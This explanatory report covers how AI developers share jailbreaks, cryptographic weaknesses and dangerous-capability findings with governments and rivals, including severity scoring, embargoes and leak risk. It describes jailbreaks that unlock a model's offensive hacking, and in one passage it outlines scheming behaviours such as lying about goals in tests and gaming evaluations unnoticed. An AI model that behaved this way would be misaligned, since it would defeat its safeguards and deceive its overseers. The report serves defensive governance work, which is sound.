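# Sharing AI vulnerabilities and commercially sensitive information with governments and rival developers: risks and safeguards

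## What is shared, who receives it and what can go wrong

Companies that build AI models find flaws in their own models, in competitors' models and, increasingly, in ordinary software that their models examine. They share some of these findings with government bodies and one another, because the company that finds a flaw often cannot fix it and officials want warning of a dangerous model before it reaches the public. Most of this sharing involves frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Much of it is voluntary, although some laws now require reports of serious incidents.

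A report detailed enough to help an engineer repair a flaw can often help an attacker exploit it too. The most dangerous part is the working example, meaning the prompt, code or data that reproduces the flaw. A report may also contain commercially sensitive information, such as training methods, costs or release dates, whose disclosure would help a competitor or harm the owner.

In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed one such transfer in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public.

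### Three kinds of material

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone defeat the security or safeguards of a system. Many vulnerabilities in AI models are found through jailbreaks, techniques that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), which followed a workshop of security specialists, lawyers and officials, explains how these flaws differ from ordinary software bugs. A software company can usually patch a bug, but the developer of an AI model may have to retrain it, which is expensive and somewhat reduces its ordinary performance. In some cases no repair is feasible. Developers may therefore leave a model online with a known flaw and try to limit the damage, so a leaked report about the model can stay useful to attackers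 for a long time. However, a flaw in one version of a model may be absent from the next, so a recipient cannot always reproduce what the sender saw.

AI models also find flaws in other people's software and in the mathematics it relies on. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how company researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme intended to withstand quantum computers, and to improve attacks on a reduced form of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither result affected systems in use. When an AI developer finds flaws of this kind, someone else owns the product and must fix it.

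Findings about dangerous capabilities can concern a model that works exactly as intended but could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a network. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, and that it would at first limit the model's strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers. Because there is no flaw to patch in such a case, recipients can only prepare, restrict access or strengthen whatever the model might attack.

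A single discovery can belong to two of these groups. The cryptography findings concerned weaknesses in systems that the whole internet uses, but they also showed what unreleased models could do, which seems to have alarmed officials at least as much. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could if they devoted enough computing power to it.

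Safety information, especially in reports on capabilities, often includes commercial information. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, listed what developers could tell governments before they train a model. To take an example based on that list, suppose a developer tells a government testing institute when training will end (March), how much computing power it will use, that the data include biological sequences, and that the model will probably approach a risk threshold. The institute can then arrange for biologists to be available in April. A competitor with the same information could estimate the product's launch date, training cost and performance, and release its own model sooner. Copyright holders might search the description of the data for grounds to sue.

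Redacting a capability estimate hides little if the developer still discloses training time, computing power and dataset size. Belfield noted that officials can check such figures against one another, because those three together give a fair idea of capability. A competitor can use them to estimate capability too.

### Who receives it, and why

Regulators need this information to judge whether companies are obeying the law and keeping their own safety promises. Some rules apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, so a regulator cannot tell whether those rules cover a model without knowing how much computing power was used to train it.

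Testing institutes are public bodies that evaluate models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Its staff can plan a proper evaluation only if they know when a model will be ready and what dangers the developer expects.

Security agencies get involved when a finding affects national defence or infrastructure that everyone relies on. In the United States these include the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps organisations defend their networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects sensitive government systems. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about their progress on the mathematics of encryption. He described the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff both to probe the top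 models and to deal with an unexpected encryption crisis. The NSA used the information defensively by publishing guidance on moving to newer encryption.

Rival developers need to know about vulnerabilities because a technique that defeats one company's safeguards may defeat another's, and because outsiders notice things that a company's own testers miss. *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (Bloomberg Law, 2025) reports that the second reason led the two companies to evaluate each other's public models in the summer of 2025. *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests* (The Decoder) reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more vulnerable in simulated misuse. OpenAI could act on such a result, but a less friendly competitor could also use it in a sales pitch.

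Some information passes through intermediaries. The Frontier Model Forum (FMF), an industry-supported non-profit, passes safety information between Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a central clearinghouse for software flaws. It receives findings, assesses them and sends them to those who must act. Finders then don't have to track down every affected company, and one body can decide which repairs are most urgent. But this also puts many unrepaired flaws in one place. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) noted that the administration had not specified which agency would run Gold Eagle from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data.

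### Sharing, reporting and responding

People often use "information sharing" for all of this. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities:

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Continuously, ahead of any harm | After an event that meets a set threshold | As soon as someone identifies an incident |
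| Direction | Between companies, researchers and governments | Usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Official awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |

A developer's staff might discover a jailbreak that nobody has yet used to cause harm. If they warn their counterparts at other companies, that is information sharing, which is normally voluntary. If a criminal later uses the jailbreak and the damage crosses a legal threshold, the developer must formally notify an authority, which is incident reporting. The work its engineers do meanwhile to close accounts and repair the safeguard is incident response.

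The FMF is concerned about rules that blur these activities. If taking part in a sharing forum can trigger a duty to report to a regulator, a company's lawyers will advise it to share less there. The company would first hold back near misses and early warnings, which no law requires it to disclose and which are the most useful for prevention. Broad definitions of an "incident" also overwhelm the authority with minor reports, and a duty to report does not create a team able to act on the reports it receives.

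Reporting laws would bind the FMF's members, so they have an interest in high thresholds. The brief also gives no example of a company that withheld a warning for fear of a regulator. But its reasoning about incentives is sound, because sharing depends on trust, and a company has good reason to withhold a warning if it expects that sharing it will lead to a fine, a lawsuit or the loss of a competitive advantage.

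### The risks

Leakage is the most obvious danger. It exists before any report goes out, since the developers hold the same material and largely police their own security. VandeHei wrote that intelligence officials worried China could steal the companies' cryptographic work and use it to make progress. Sharing increases the risk because each new recipient adds computers that can be broken into and people who may talk.

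A recipient may also exploit what it receives. A government that spies on foreign networks can gain more from a flaw that stays open than from one that is fixed. The NSA does some of the most advanced code-breaking in the world, so it is the agency best qualified to assess a weakness in encryption and also among those with the most use for one. VandeHei did not report that the NSA had exploited the companies' findings.

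When companies share information with each other, the worry is that a rival will use it to compete. A rival might study a jailbreak to improve its own product, or time a launch around another firm's safety problem. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public when OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" rating. Private notice of a finding that restricted a major release would have been very valuable to a competitor.

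Sharing information might also lead rivals to collude. Competition authorities sometimes treat release dates and cost structures as sensitive, and companies that exchange them could end up coordinating launches or prices in the name of safety. Belfield argued that publishing such facts or giving them to a government should raise no competition concern. The concern arises when a select group of competitors shares them privately.

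Officials may also punish the company that reports, or restrict it more than the finding warrants. After hearing from the developers, the Trump administration asked them to pause their work on encryption, and VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. He thought the government had acted sensibly, and a request to pause may well be a proportionate response to a finding of this size. But a company deciding whether to report its next discovery will remember what happened after the last one. Belfield argued, by contrast, that governments are likely to overreact when they learn of a powerful model only from the launch announcement. He is probably right about surprise, but early notice also gives officials grounds for a restriction, and the effect of that notice will depend on how they have treated earlier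 reports.

Confidential exchange can also hide problems from the public. The encryption findings stayed secret for months, and VandeHei likened the NSA's unpublicised scrutiny of new models to "a secret regulatory regime". *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the companies will not publish their methods. That makes the attacks harder to copy but leaves outside cryptographers unable to check how serious they are. Partial disclosure also caused problems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets.

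These are all reasons to share less, but flaws that nobody passes on may stay unrepaired. In 2023 Musser and colleagues found that organisations rarely told anyone else about the AI vulnerabilities or attacks they had seen, and that no trusted forum existed for doing so. They expected most problems to go unnoticed until long after attackers had exploited them. Such forums have since appeared, and FMF members now exchange jailbreaks under a 2025 agreement. The argument for sharing has nevertheless grown stronger, because keeping a flaw secret does not stop others from finding it independently. Two companies separately found weaknesses in the internet's cryptography within months of each other, and a third could do the same without telling anyone.

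### Promises to share

Governments first tried using voluntary commitments to get companies to share information. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies agreed to "work toward information sharing among companies and governments" about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards. They also agreed to set up or join a forum for this purpose. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple the following year.

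The text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allows the sixteen organisations that signed it in May 2024 to withhold information from the public if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They should still give more detail to trusted actors, including their home governments, "as appropriate", which leaves each company to decide what is appropriate. A company's home government is that of the country where it has its headquarters. The signatories included American, Chinese, Emirati, French and South Korean organisations, so which government learns of a flaw may depend on which organisation finds it.

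*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the 2023 promises with what the sixteen signatories had themselves published by the end of 2024. All sixteen had joined a forum, but this result came from membership of a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, and the researchers found no evidence that companies passed the consortium anything confidential. Only seven (43.8%) belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks. Nine (56.3%) showed evidence of sharing with other companies. Two (12.5%), OpenAI and Anthropic, showed evidence of sharing non-public information with government, through agreements that gave the institute direct access to their models. These figures are best read as a minimum, because a company that shared in secret, as security might require, would have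 scored zero, and the cut-off date came before the FMF agreement.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the written safety policies of twelve companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Seven scored 25% or less on sharing with peers and governments. Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored highest, at 90%, because they stated what they would share and with whom. OpenAI had met every one of Wang and colleagues' sharing indicators but scored 10% here, because its policy mentioned working with government and industry but did not specify what the company would tell them. Companies can also weaken their commitments. In February 2025 xAI's policy committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases, but by August the wording was "we may notify".

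## Sorting a finding into parts and rating its severity

A developer can report a vulnerability without handing over everything it knows. Intelligence agencies often write a "tearline" version of a secret report, which gives partners the substance without revealing sources or methods. *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing* (Pistillo and Stix, 2024) suggests that government testing institutes do the same when they warn foreign counterparts about dangerous AI capabilities. Developers can use the technique too, if they first work out what each recipient needs.

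### The parts of a finding

A jailbreak report can have up to eight parts. The table gives a starting point for dividing them among a rival developer whose model has the same flaw, a testing institute such as CAISI, a security agency such as CISA or the NSA, and the public.

| Part | Affected rival | Testing institute | Security agency | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| That a flaw exists | Yes | Yes | If it threatens defence or infrastructure | After the fix |
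| Which systems it affects | Only its own | All of them | Those it protects | After the fix |
| Severity | Rating for its own model | All ratings, with reasons | Rating | After the fix |
| How it works | Enough to find and block it | Enough to check the rating | Only if it must defend against it | In general terms, after the fix |
| Working example | Only if a description is not enough | Only if it will repeat the test | Rarely | No |
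| Harmful outputs | Topic only | Samples, for specialists | Samples in its own field | No |
| The fix | Enough to build its own | Yes, for testing | That one exists | That one exists |
| Commercial details | No | Only what a test requires | No | No |

Some parts of a finding other than the working example are riskier than they seem. If a jailbreak got a model to explain how to make a pathogen, the explanation stays dangerous after the developer has blocked the jailbreak. A rival's engineers can usually start their repair knowing only that the answers concerned pathogens. A fix can also reveal the flaw it repairs. Anthropic notes that attackers can sometimes build a software exploit by studying a security patch. Similarly, a detailed description of what a new filter detects might help someone get around it.

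Commercial details often get into a report by accident. A screenshot might show the name of an unreleased model, or a test log might show how much computing power the developer used. The engineer who found the flaw may not notice these details, so a second person should check for them before the report leaves the company.

Under this scheme, security agencies are told little about the method because some of them also attack foreign networks. An exception makes sense when only the agency has the skill to assess a finding, as with the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2026.

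### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Recipients use severity to decide how quickly to act, so they need to agree on what a rating means. Software companies use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) pointed out that jailbreaks had no equivalent, so developers had no common way to decide what to fix first and governments had no standard for when to act. Anthropic began drafting such a system with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, its programme that gives trusted organisations access to its strongest models for cyber defence.

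In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale. It has five levels. CJS-0 is for findings of informational interest only and CJS-4 is for critical ones, with low, medium and high severity in between. Each step up is supposed to be several times more serious than the last. The level depends on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
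|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | It matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many offensive tasks it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
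| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

The scorer rates capability gain first. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use. Otherwise the scorer adds up the four scores and uses the total to set a provisional level. The scorer may raise this level but not lower it. For example, the scorer may raise it if a single output needs its own response, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak, or if the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with other unfixed findings.

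Capability gain concerns skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill at using language models. A jailbreak that takes a week of expert prompting and then does work few hackers could manage would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. If the model produces many attacks and only an expert can tell which ones work, its capability gain is lower, because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

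Anthropic's worked example uses Log4Shell, a severe flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. Anthropic assumes that no other tool could have found the flaw that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have provided a large capability gain. If a jailbroken model did the same thing today, the rating would be CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, described other examples from the draft. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safeguards across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a database attack from common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

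A severity rating can go out of date, so recipients should know when the developer made it and which tools it used for comparison. Capability gain tends to fall as other models improve, while discoverability can rise. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret scores zero on discoverability, but the score could jump to the maximum if the report leaks. The rating on a confidential report is therefore partly based on the assumption that every recipient will protect it. A developer deciding how tightly to guard a report should instead work out what the rating would be if the technique became public.

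### Who scores, and what the scale omits

Developers will often rate the severity of jailbreaks of their own models, and they have an incentive to rate it low. A low rating means less urgent work, less embarrassment and less chance that officials will restrict the model. After the US government restricted Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak in June 2026, Anthropic judged that all the jailbreaks reported for the model so far were minor. Its evidence was that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same software flaws in its tests as the jailbroken Fable 5 had. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had the most to lose from a high rating. In a later system card, it reported no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, again assessing its own product.

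Others may exaggerate a finding's severity. A rival might benefit if officials overrated a competitor's jailbreak, and a researcher who wants recognition has a reason to score high. The rule against lowering a provisional level makes an inflated score hard to correct, and it does not raise four scores that started too low.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares a scale run by AI developers to a vulnerability scoring system run by software vendors. The newsletter's author would prefer to move the work to an independent body, most naturally OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security standards and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The author helped found the scoring project, and other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

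*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed that CAISI and the NSA assess severity instead. They would reproduce the attack and its variants and try them on other developers' models. This would independently check capability gain, the score most open to argument. But someone would have to give the agencies a working attack, and the NSA has its own uses for working attacks. CAISI has already tested Fable 5's safeguards, so it could probably check many ratings without the NSA's help.

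The CJS scale covers only cyberattacks, so it has no rating for a jailbreak that helps someone build a biological weapon, even if the same technique also unlocks hacking. CNAS proposes a broader assessment that covers whether a jailbreak works across several subjects, how dangerous the resulting content is, and how many people could obtain or reproduce the technique. It also distinguishes a jailbreak that works for one answer from one that keeps working through a long autonomous task. Anthropic could extend its own scale to biology, but ease of weaponization would have to include laboratory work and materials as well as prompting.

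The four criteria also leave out where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that a jailbreak of a customer service chatbot and the same jailbreak of a model with access to a company's production systems are very different events. CVSS scores, which rate software flaws, have a similar gap. They do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or can reach the system that contains it, and according to Resilient Cyber, CISA has stopped using them to set repair deadlines for federal agencies. A CJS rating is useful for deciding which reports to read first, but the recipient still has to consider what its own model can access.

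### Two proposals for deciding who sees what

A severity rating does not determine who should receive each part of a finding. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sorting information by subject. Only governments would receive details of how a developer builds and deploys its models, such as training methods, data and computing power. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contribute information of their own. An incident report would describe the dangerous use but leave out the model's architecture and training. Developers could remove their names from the versions sent to rivals and outside experts, although a rival may be able to guess the source from the tests described.

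Sorting information by category protects commercial secrets better than dangerous ones. In Kolt and colleagues' cybersecurity list, data centre locations go only to governments, while the results of simulated break-ins and disclosed exploits also go to rivals and outside experts. These could easily include a working example of an attack. The categories also overlap. Kolt and colleagues acknowledged that a technique for aligning a model can be both a capability and a safeguard. Their list also restricts known flaws in a developer's software components to governments but shares the results of vulnerability scans more widely, and those results could reveal the same flaws.

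Pistillo and Stix instead sort information by how close a model is to a "red line", a level of risk that is unacceptable without adequate safeguards. They break a dangerous capability into the simpler skills it depends on and arrange these in zones. Their example is scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that conflict with those of its developers. An early zone includes a model's ability to reason about itself, a later one includes lying about its goals in tests, and the last covers gaming evaluations without anyone noticing. Developers would tell a testing institute about each skill when they first found it.

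The institute would protect the information more tightly as the model approached the red line. Pistillo and Stix thought the British institute was probably already marking developers' information "official-sensitive-commercial". For the last zones, a government might classify the information and discuss it only with company staff who hold security clearances.

A dangerous finding's zone is a better guide than its subject to how carefully a recipient should handle it. But Pistillo and Stix designed the zones for capabilities, and a jailbreak removes the barrier to a capability the model already has. A developer would therefore have to place the unlocked capability in a zone and protect the jailbreak accordingly. The scheme also needs companies to agree on red lines, and in 2024 they defined their thresholds differently. Reports from the earliest zones could overwhelm an institute with minor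 findings, which the Frontier Model Forum fears would also result from broad definitions of an "incident".

The two approaches work best together because sorting by subject keeps training details away from rivals, and sorting by danger keeps working examples away from most people. A developer should send a part of a finding only if it passes both tests.

### Labels that limit onward sharing

Once a developer has divided a report, it has to tell recipients how far each part may travel. Cybersecurity teams do this with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels maintained by the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)* defines them as follows:

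- **RED:** only the individuals who receive it, such as the people in a meeting.
- **AMBER:** people in the recipient's organisation and its clients who need it to protect themselves or prevent further harm.
- **AMBER+STRICT:** people in the recipient's organisation who need it, and nobody outside.
- **GREEN:** the recipient's wider community, but not through public channels.
- **CLEAR:** anyone.

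CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) allows different labels within one document if the sender marks where each begins and ends. A developer can therefore label the existence of a flaw GREEN and the method AMBER+STRICT.

The labels are a convention without legal force, so they do not override legal duties or freedom of information laws. The White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024) says that the government follows the labels on voluntarily shared cybersecurity information "when not in conflict with existing law or policy". The main penalty for ignoring a label is that people stop sending the recipient information.

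Senders can also choose the wrong label. According to CISA, cybersecurity staff at a government agency may pass AMBER information to national security agencies that need to know it. If a developer sends an AMBER report to a civilian agency, the NSA might therefore get it too. AMBER+STRICT prevents this unless the developer gives permission, though the agency may still use what it has learned to protect others. Senders can also make mistakes on telephone calls by not stating a label, because listeners should treat unlabeled information as CLEAR.

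FIRST's definition of an "organisation" can include all the members of an information-sharing group, such as an industry forum, which might let AMBER+STRICT material reach every member. CISA's guide requires the sender's permission first. A developer can avoid the ambiguity by naming the companies that may see the report.

None of the labels restricts how a recipient uses the information internally. A rival could study a jailbreak labeled AMBER+STRICT to improve its own products without breaking the rules on sharing. The sender can add a written condition, and one of CISA's sample conditions bars service providers from using information on behalf of other clients. A developer could likewise require a rival to use the information only to repair its own safeguards.

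### A jailbreak that affects three developers

Suppose developer A is testing an unreleased model and discovers a jailbreak that gets the model to find and exploit unknown flaws in business software. A's staff try the jailbreak on public models from developers B and C, and it defeats the safeguards of both.

A rates the jailbreak separately for each model. Its own model produces expert-level attacks on many kinds of software, so A rates the jailbreak CJS-3 there, even though discoverability is zero while the technique stays secret. B's model is weaker and finds only flaws that ordinary scanners already detect, so A rates it CJS-0. C's model is as capable as A's, but C's customers also let it operate inside their networks. The four scores do not reflect that access, so C might reasonably raise its rating to CJS-4. The capability gain from C's model is not small just because A's model can do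 the same, since attackers cannot yet use A's model and its safeguards would normally block the request.

A then writes separate reports for B and C, as Anthropic asks researchers to do in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* when a flaw affects several AI services. B learns nothing about C's model, so it can't mention that model's weakness in a sales pitch. An outside researcher might be less free to warn everyone. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, for example, requires participants to sign a non-disclosure agreement.

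Each report gives the rating for the recipient's own model and describes the technique and A's fix, all under AMBER+STRICT. C's engineers reproduce the jailbreak from the description. B's engineers cannot, so A sends the working example, marked RED, to the two of them who will make the repair. A has to send it to both because RED forbids one engineer from showing it to the other.

A tells B and C that the harmful outputs were attacks on business software but does not send them the attacks. The attacks reveal vulnerabilities in other companies' products, so A reports each vulnerability to the company that owns the software.

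CAISI receives the list of affected models, the three ratings and the reasons for them. It also gets the working example, because its staff will check the ratings and test A's new filter. They need to know that the jailbreak works on an unreleased model, but A puts this in a separate document so that it is not passed on with the rest of the report. A leaves out the model's training cost and the names of its customers, which are irrelevant to the test.

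If the jailbreak also produced dangerous answers about biology, A would have to describe that risk to CAISI separately, because the CJS ratings would not cover it. In that case, a low CJS rating for B's model would not justify B delaying the fix.

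## Choosing recipients and timing to limit leaks

Developer A, in the example above, had only two rivals and a testing institute to warn. A flaw in widely used software can involve many more people. Some 70% of websites use the programming language PHP, according to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026). In October 2026, PHP's maintainers were preparing to repair two critical flaws with close to 100 vendors under an embargo, a period in which recipients keep a finding secret while they prepare fixes. The news got out two days before the planned release.

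### How an embargo works

A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, so everyone who must install or distribute it needs to be ready at the same moment. A typical embargo runs as follows:

1. The finder tells whoever can repair the flaw, and nobody else until they have reproduced it.
2. Together they choose a release date and hour. They also agree who may change it and what would justify a change.
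3. They list the other organisations whose help they need before the release, and write down what each will do.
4. Each organisation accepts the terms and names the people who will read the report before it sees any details.
5. Recipients join in the order in which their work has to start. Engineers who write the fix come first, followed by companies that package it for customers and then by those that only need to block attacks.
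6. Everyone works out of public view until the agreed hour, when they release the fix together and tell users what to do.
7. Recipients delete the working example once they no longer need it.

The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) warns that a descriptive title on a public code change is enough to reveal a flaw. Maintainers may announce the date of an upcoming security release, but not which component or versions it concerns. The guide also tells them to keep in touch with the person who reported the flaw, who may eventually publish it if they hear nothing.

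The hardest choice is whom to include. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026), an interview with a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, explains why so many organisations had to know about the PHP flaws before the fix was released. PHP's developers publish source code, but most website owners install a version that Debian, Red Hat or another distributor has built from it. If the distributors had heard about the flaws only on release day, their users would have waited unprotected while attackers studied the fix. Firewall companies such as Cloudflare joined so they could shield sites that were slow to update. OpenAI and the security firm Wiz contacted large cloud hosts where the PHP team had no direct contacts.

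A sender can decide whom to warn early by asking what each candidate would do with the warning before release day. A distributor, for example, would use the time to build packages. An official who would only read and file the report can be told later, unless the agency has its own systems to protect.

Developers can usually share flaws in AI models with fewer recipients than flaws in ordinary software. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can install a new filter there, and its customers don't have to update anything. The exception is a model whose weights people can download, because no repair reaches the copies they already have. Some model flaws have no complete fix, so an embargo that lasts "until the fix" may never end. The parties should set a date on which they will either publish or explicitly renew the embargo.

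### The arithmetic of adding recipients

If each of *n* recipients independently has a chance *p* of leaking a finding during the embargo, all of them keep it secret with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one leak is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

| Recipients | If each has a 0.1% chance of leaking | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 40% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% | 92% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 99% |
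| 200 | 18% | 87% | over 99% |

These percentages are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* for vulnerability reports. But a large group can be likely to leak even if each organisation in it is trustworthy. At a 1% risk per recipient, a list the size of PHP's would leak more often than not. If careful handling cut every recipient's risk from 1% to 0.1%, sharing with 100 recipients would be about as safe as sharing with ten at 1%.

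The assumption that recipients leak independently fails in several ways. If 50 recipients read a report on one shared server, and that server is the only weak point, the chance of a leak is the chance that someone breaks into it. That might be 1% instead of 39%, but a single break-in would expose everything stored there. One leak also makes others more likely, because once a rumour is circulating, a company that has kept quiet has less reason to stay quiet and may want to be the first to confirm it.

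The number of recipients is also usually larger than the number listed. An organisation that counts as one recipient may have thirty employees who read the report, some of whom mention it to friends. *p* also rises with time, because a person has more chances to reveal a secret in three months than in three days. A company that needs only three days to prepare should therefore hear about the flaw three days before the release, even if others have known for months.

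### What waiting costs

Telling very few people about a flaw reduces the risk of a leak, but if they take a long time to act, an outsider may find the same flaw in the meantime. Two studies in 2017 tried to measure how often that happens. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found that 12.7% of the vulnerabilities in its data had more than one discoverer. The figure was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones, and in both, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the original disclosure.

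The other study, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, examined about 200 zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. They estimated that such a flaw survives an average of 6.9 years between private discovery and public disclosure, according to Flashpoint, a security company that reviewed the work. RAND's announcement, *Study examines 200 real-world 'zero-day' software vulnerabilities* (2017), put the chance of two people finding the same flaw at about 5.7% a year. The RAND study used a private collection of exploits, while Herr and colleagues used public records of products that many researchers search at once. This probably explains part of the difference.

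Both studies were part of a debate over whether governments should keep flaws for their own use. According to Ablon and Herr's *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), the RAND results support either answer. A low rate of rediscovery suggests that keeping a flaw secret is fairly safe, but even a small chance that an enemy will find it may be too much. A developer that intends to repair the flaw anyway can use the rate to estimate the risk of delay. At 5.7% a year, a 90-day embargo carries a rediscovery risk of about 1.4%, only slightly more than the risk of adding one recipient with a 1% chance of leaking.

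Those estimates describe people searching without today's AI models, and the PHP case suggests that they are now far too low for some software. PHP's developers saw the first signs of one of the flaws in 2024, while fixing a problem found by an outside audit. They suspected that the flaw might be exploitable but could not find a way to exploit it. The PHP Foundation admits in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that work on a fix then stalled for months. On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began auditing PHP under an OpenAI programme called Patch the Planet. On 11 August Calif reported a way to take over a server remotely, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Wiz reported more ways to exploit it on 24 August.

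Another company found the flaw after receiving only a hint. In *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, Barnes (2026) gives the account of Dan Lorenc, who heads Chainguard, a distributor of hardened versions of common software. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. That night, its staff found the flaw with their own tools and a frontier AI model, using a basic prompt that asked for serious vulnerabilities.

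Neither coincidence shows fully independent discovery. Calif and OpenAI were both looking at PHP because of the same programme, so the shared date is less surprising than it seems, and Chainguard knew where to look. But an attacker could also learn where to look from a rumour. If a competent team can find a flaw overnight knowing only which software is affected, then the fact that the software has a flaw is nearly as sensitive as the full report.

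The faster outsiders can find a flaw, the more it makes sense to tell extra recipients who can bring the release forward. Suppose an outsider has a 1% chance of finding the flaw in any given week, and each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking it. Waiting another week then adds as much risk as telling another recipient. If AI raises the weekly chance to 5%, a week's wait adds as much risk as five recipients, and telling one more company is worthwhile if it brings the release forward by two days. This comparison slightly overstates the risk of waiting, because many of the people who rediscover flaws are defenders who report them. Nobody knows how many criminals also find them, however, because criminals don't report what they find.

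AI has also shortened the time between a patch and an attack. Dusch said that people can now turn a patch, or even a finished program without its source code, into an exploit much faster than before. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* that mass attack activity began shortly after PHP's release. Receiving a fix a day late is therefore more dangerous than it used to be, which is a reason to include more distributors before the release. Faster discovery of vulnerabilities is a reason to shorten the embargo. A sender can do both by keeping the group small while engineers write the fix, then admitting more recipients for the last few days.

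People can manage only so many embargoes at once, and an engineer tracking dozens of release dates is more likely to get one wrong. Lorenc said that Chainguard had been working through hundreds of similar disclosures every day for three months. PHP's security team published 15 vulnerabilities between July and October and dealt with more than 100 reports that proved invalid, duplicated or impossible to reproduce.

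### Leaks from Microsoft's partners

Since 2008, Microsoft has routinely given selected security companies details of flaws in its products before releasing the patches, so that their customers are protected from the day of release. It does this through the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP). The details have sometimes included sample attack code, which is effectively a working example of an attack.

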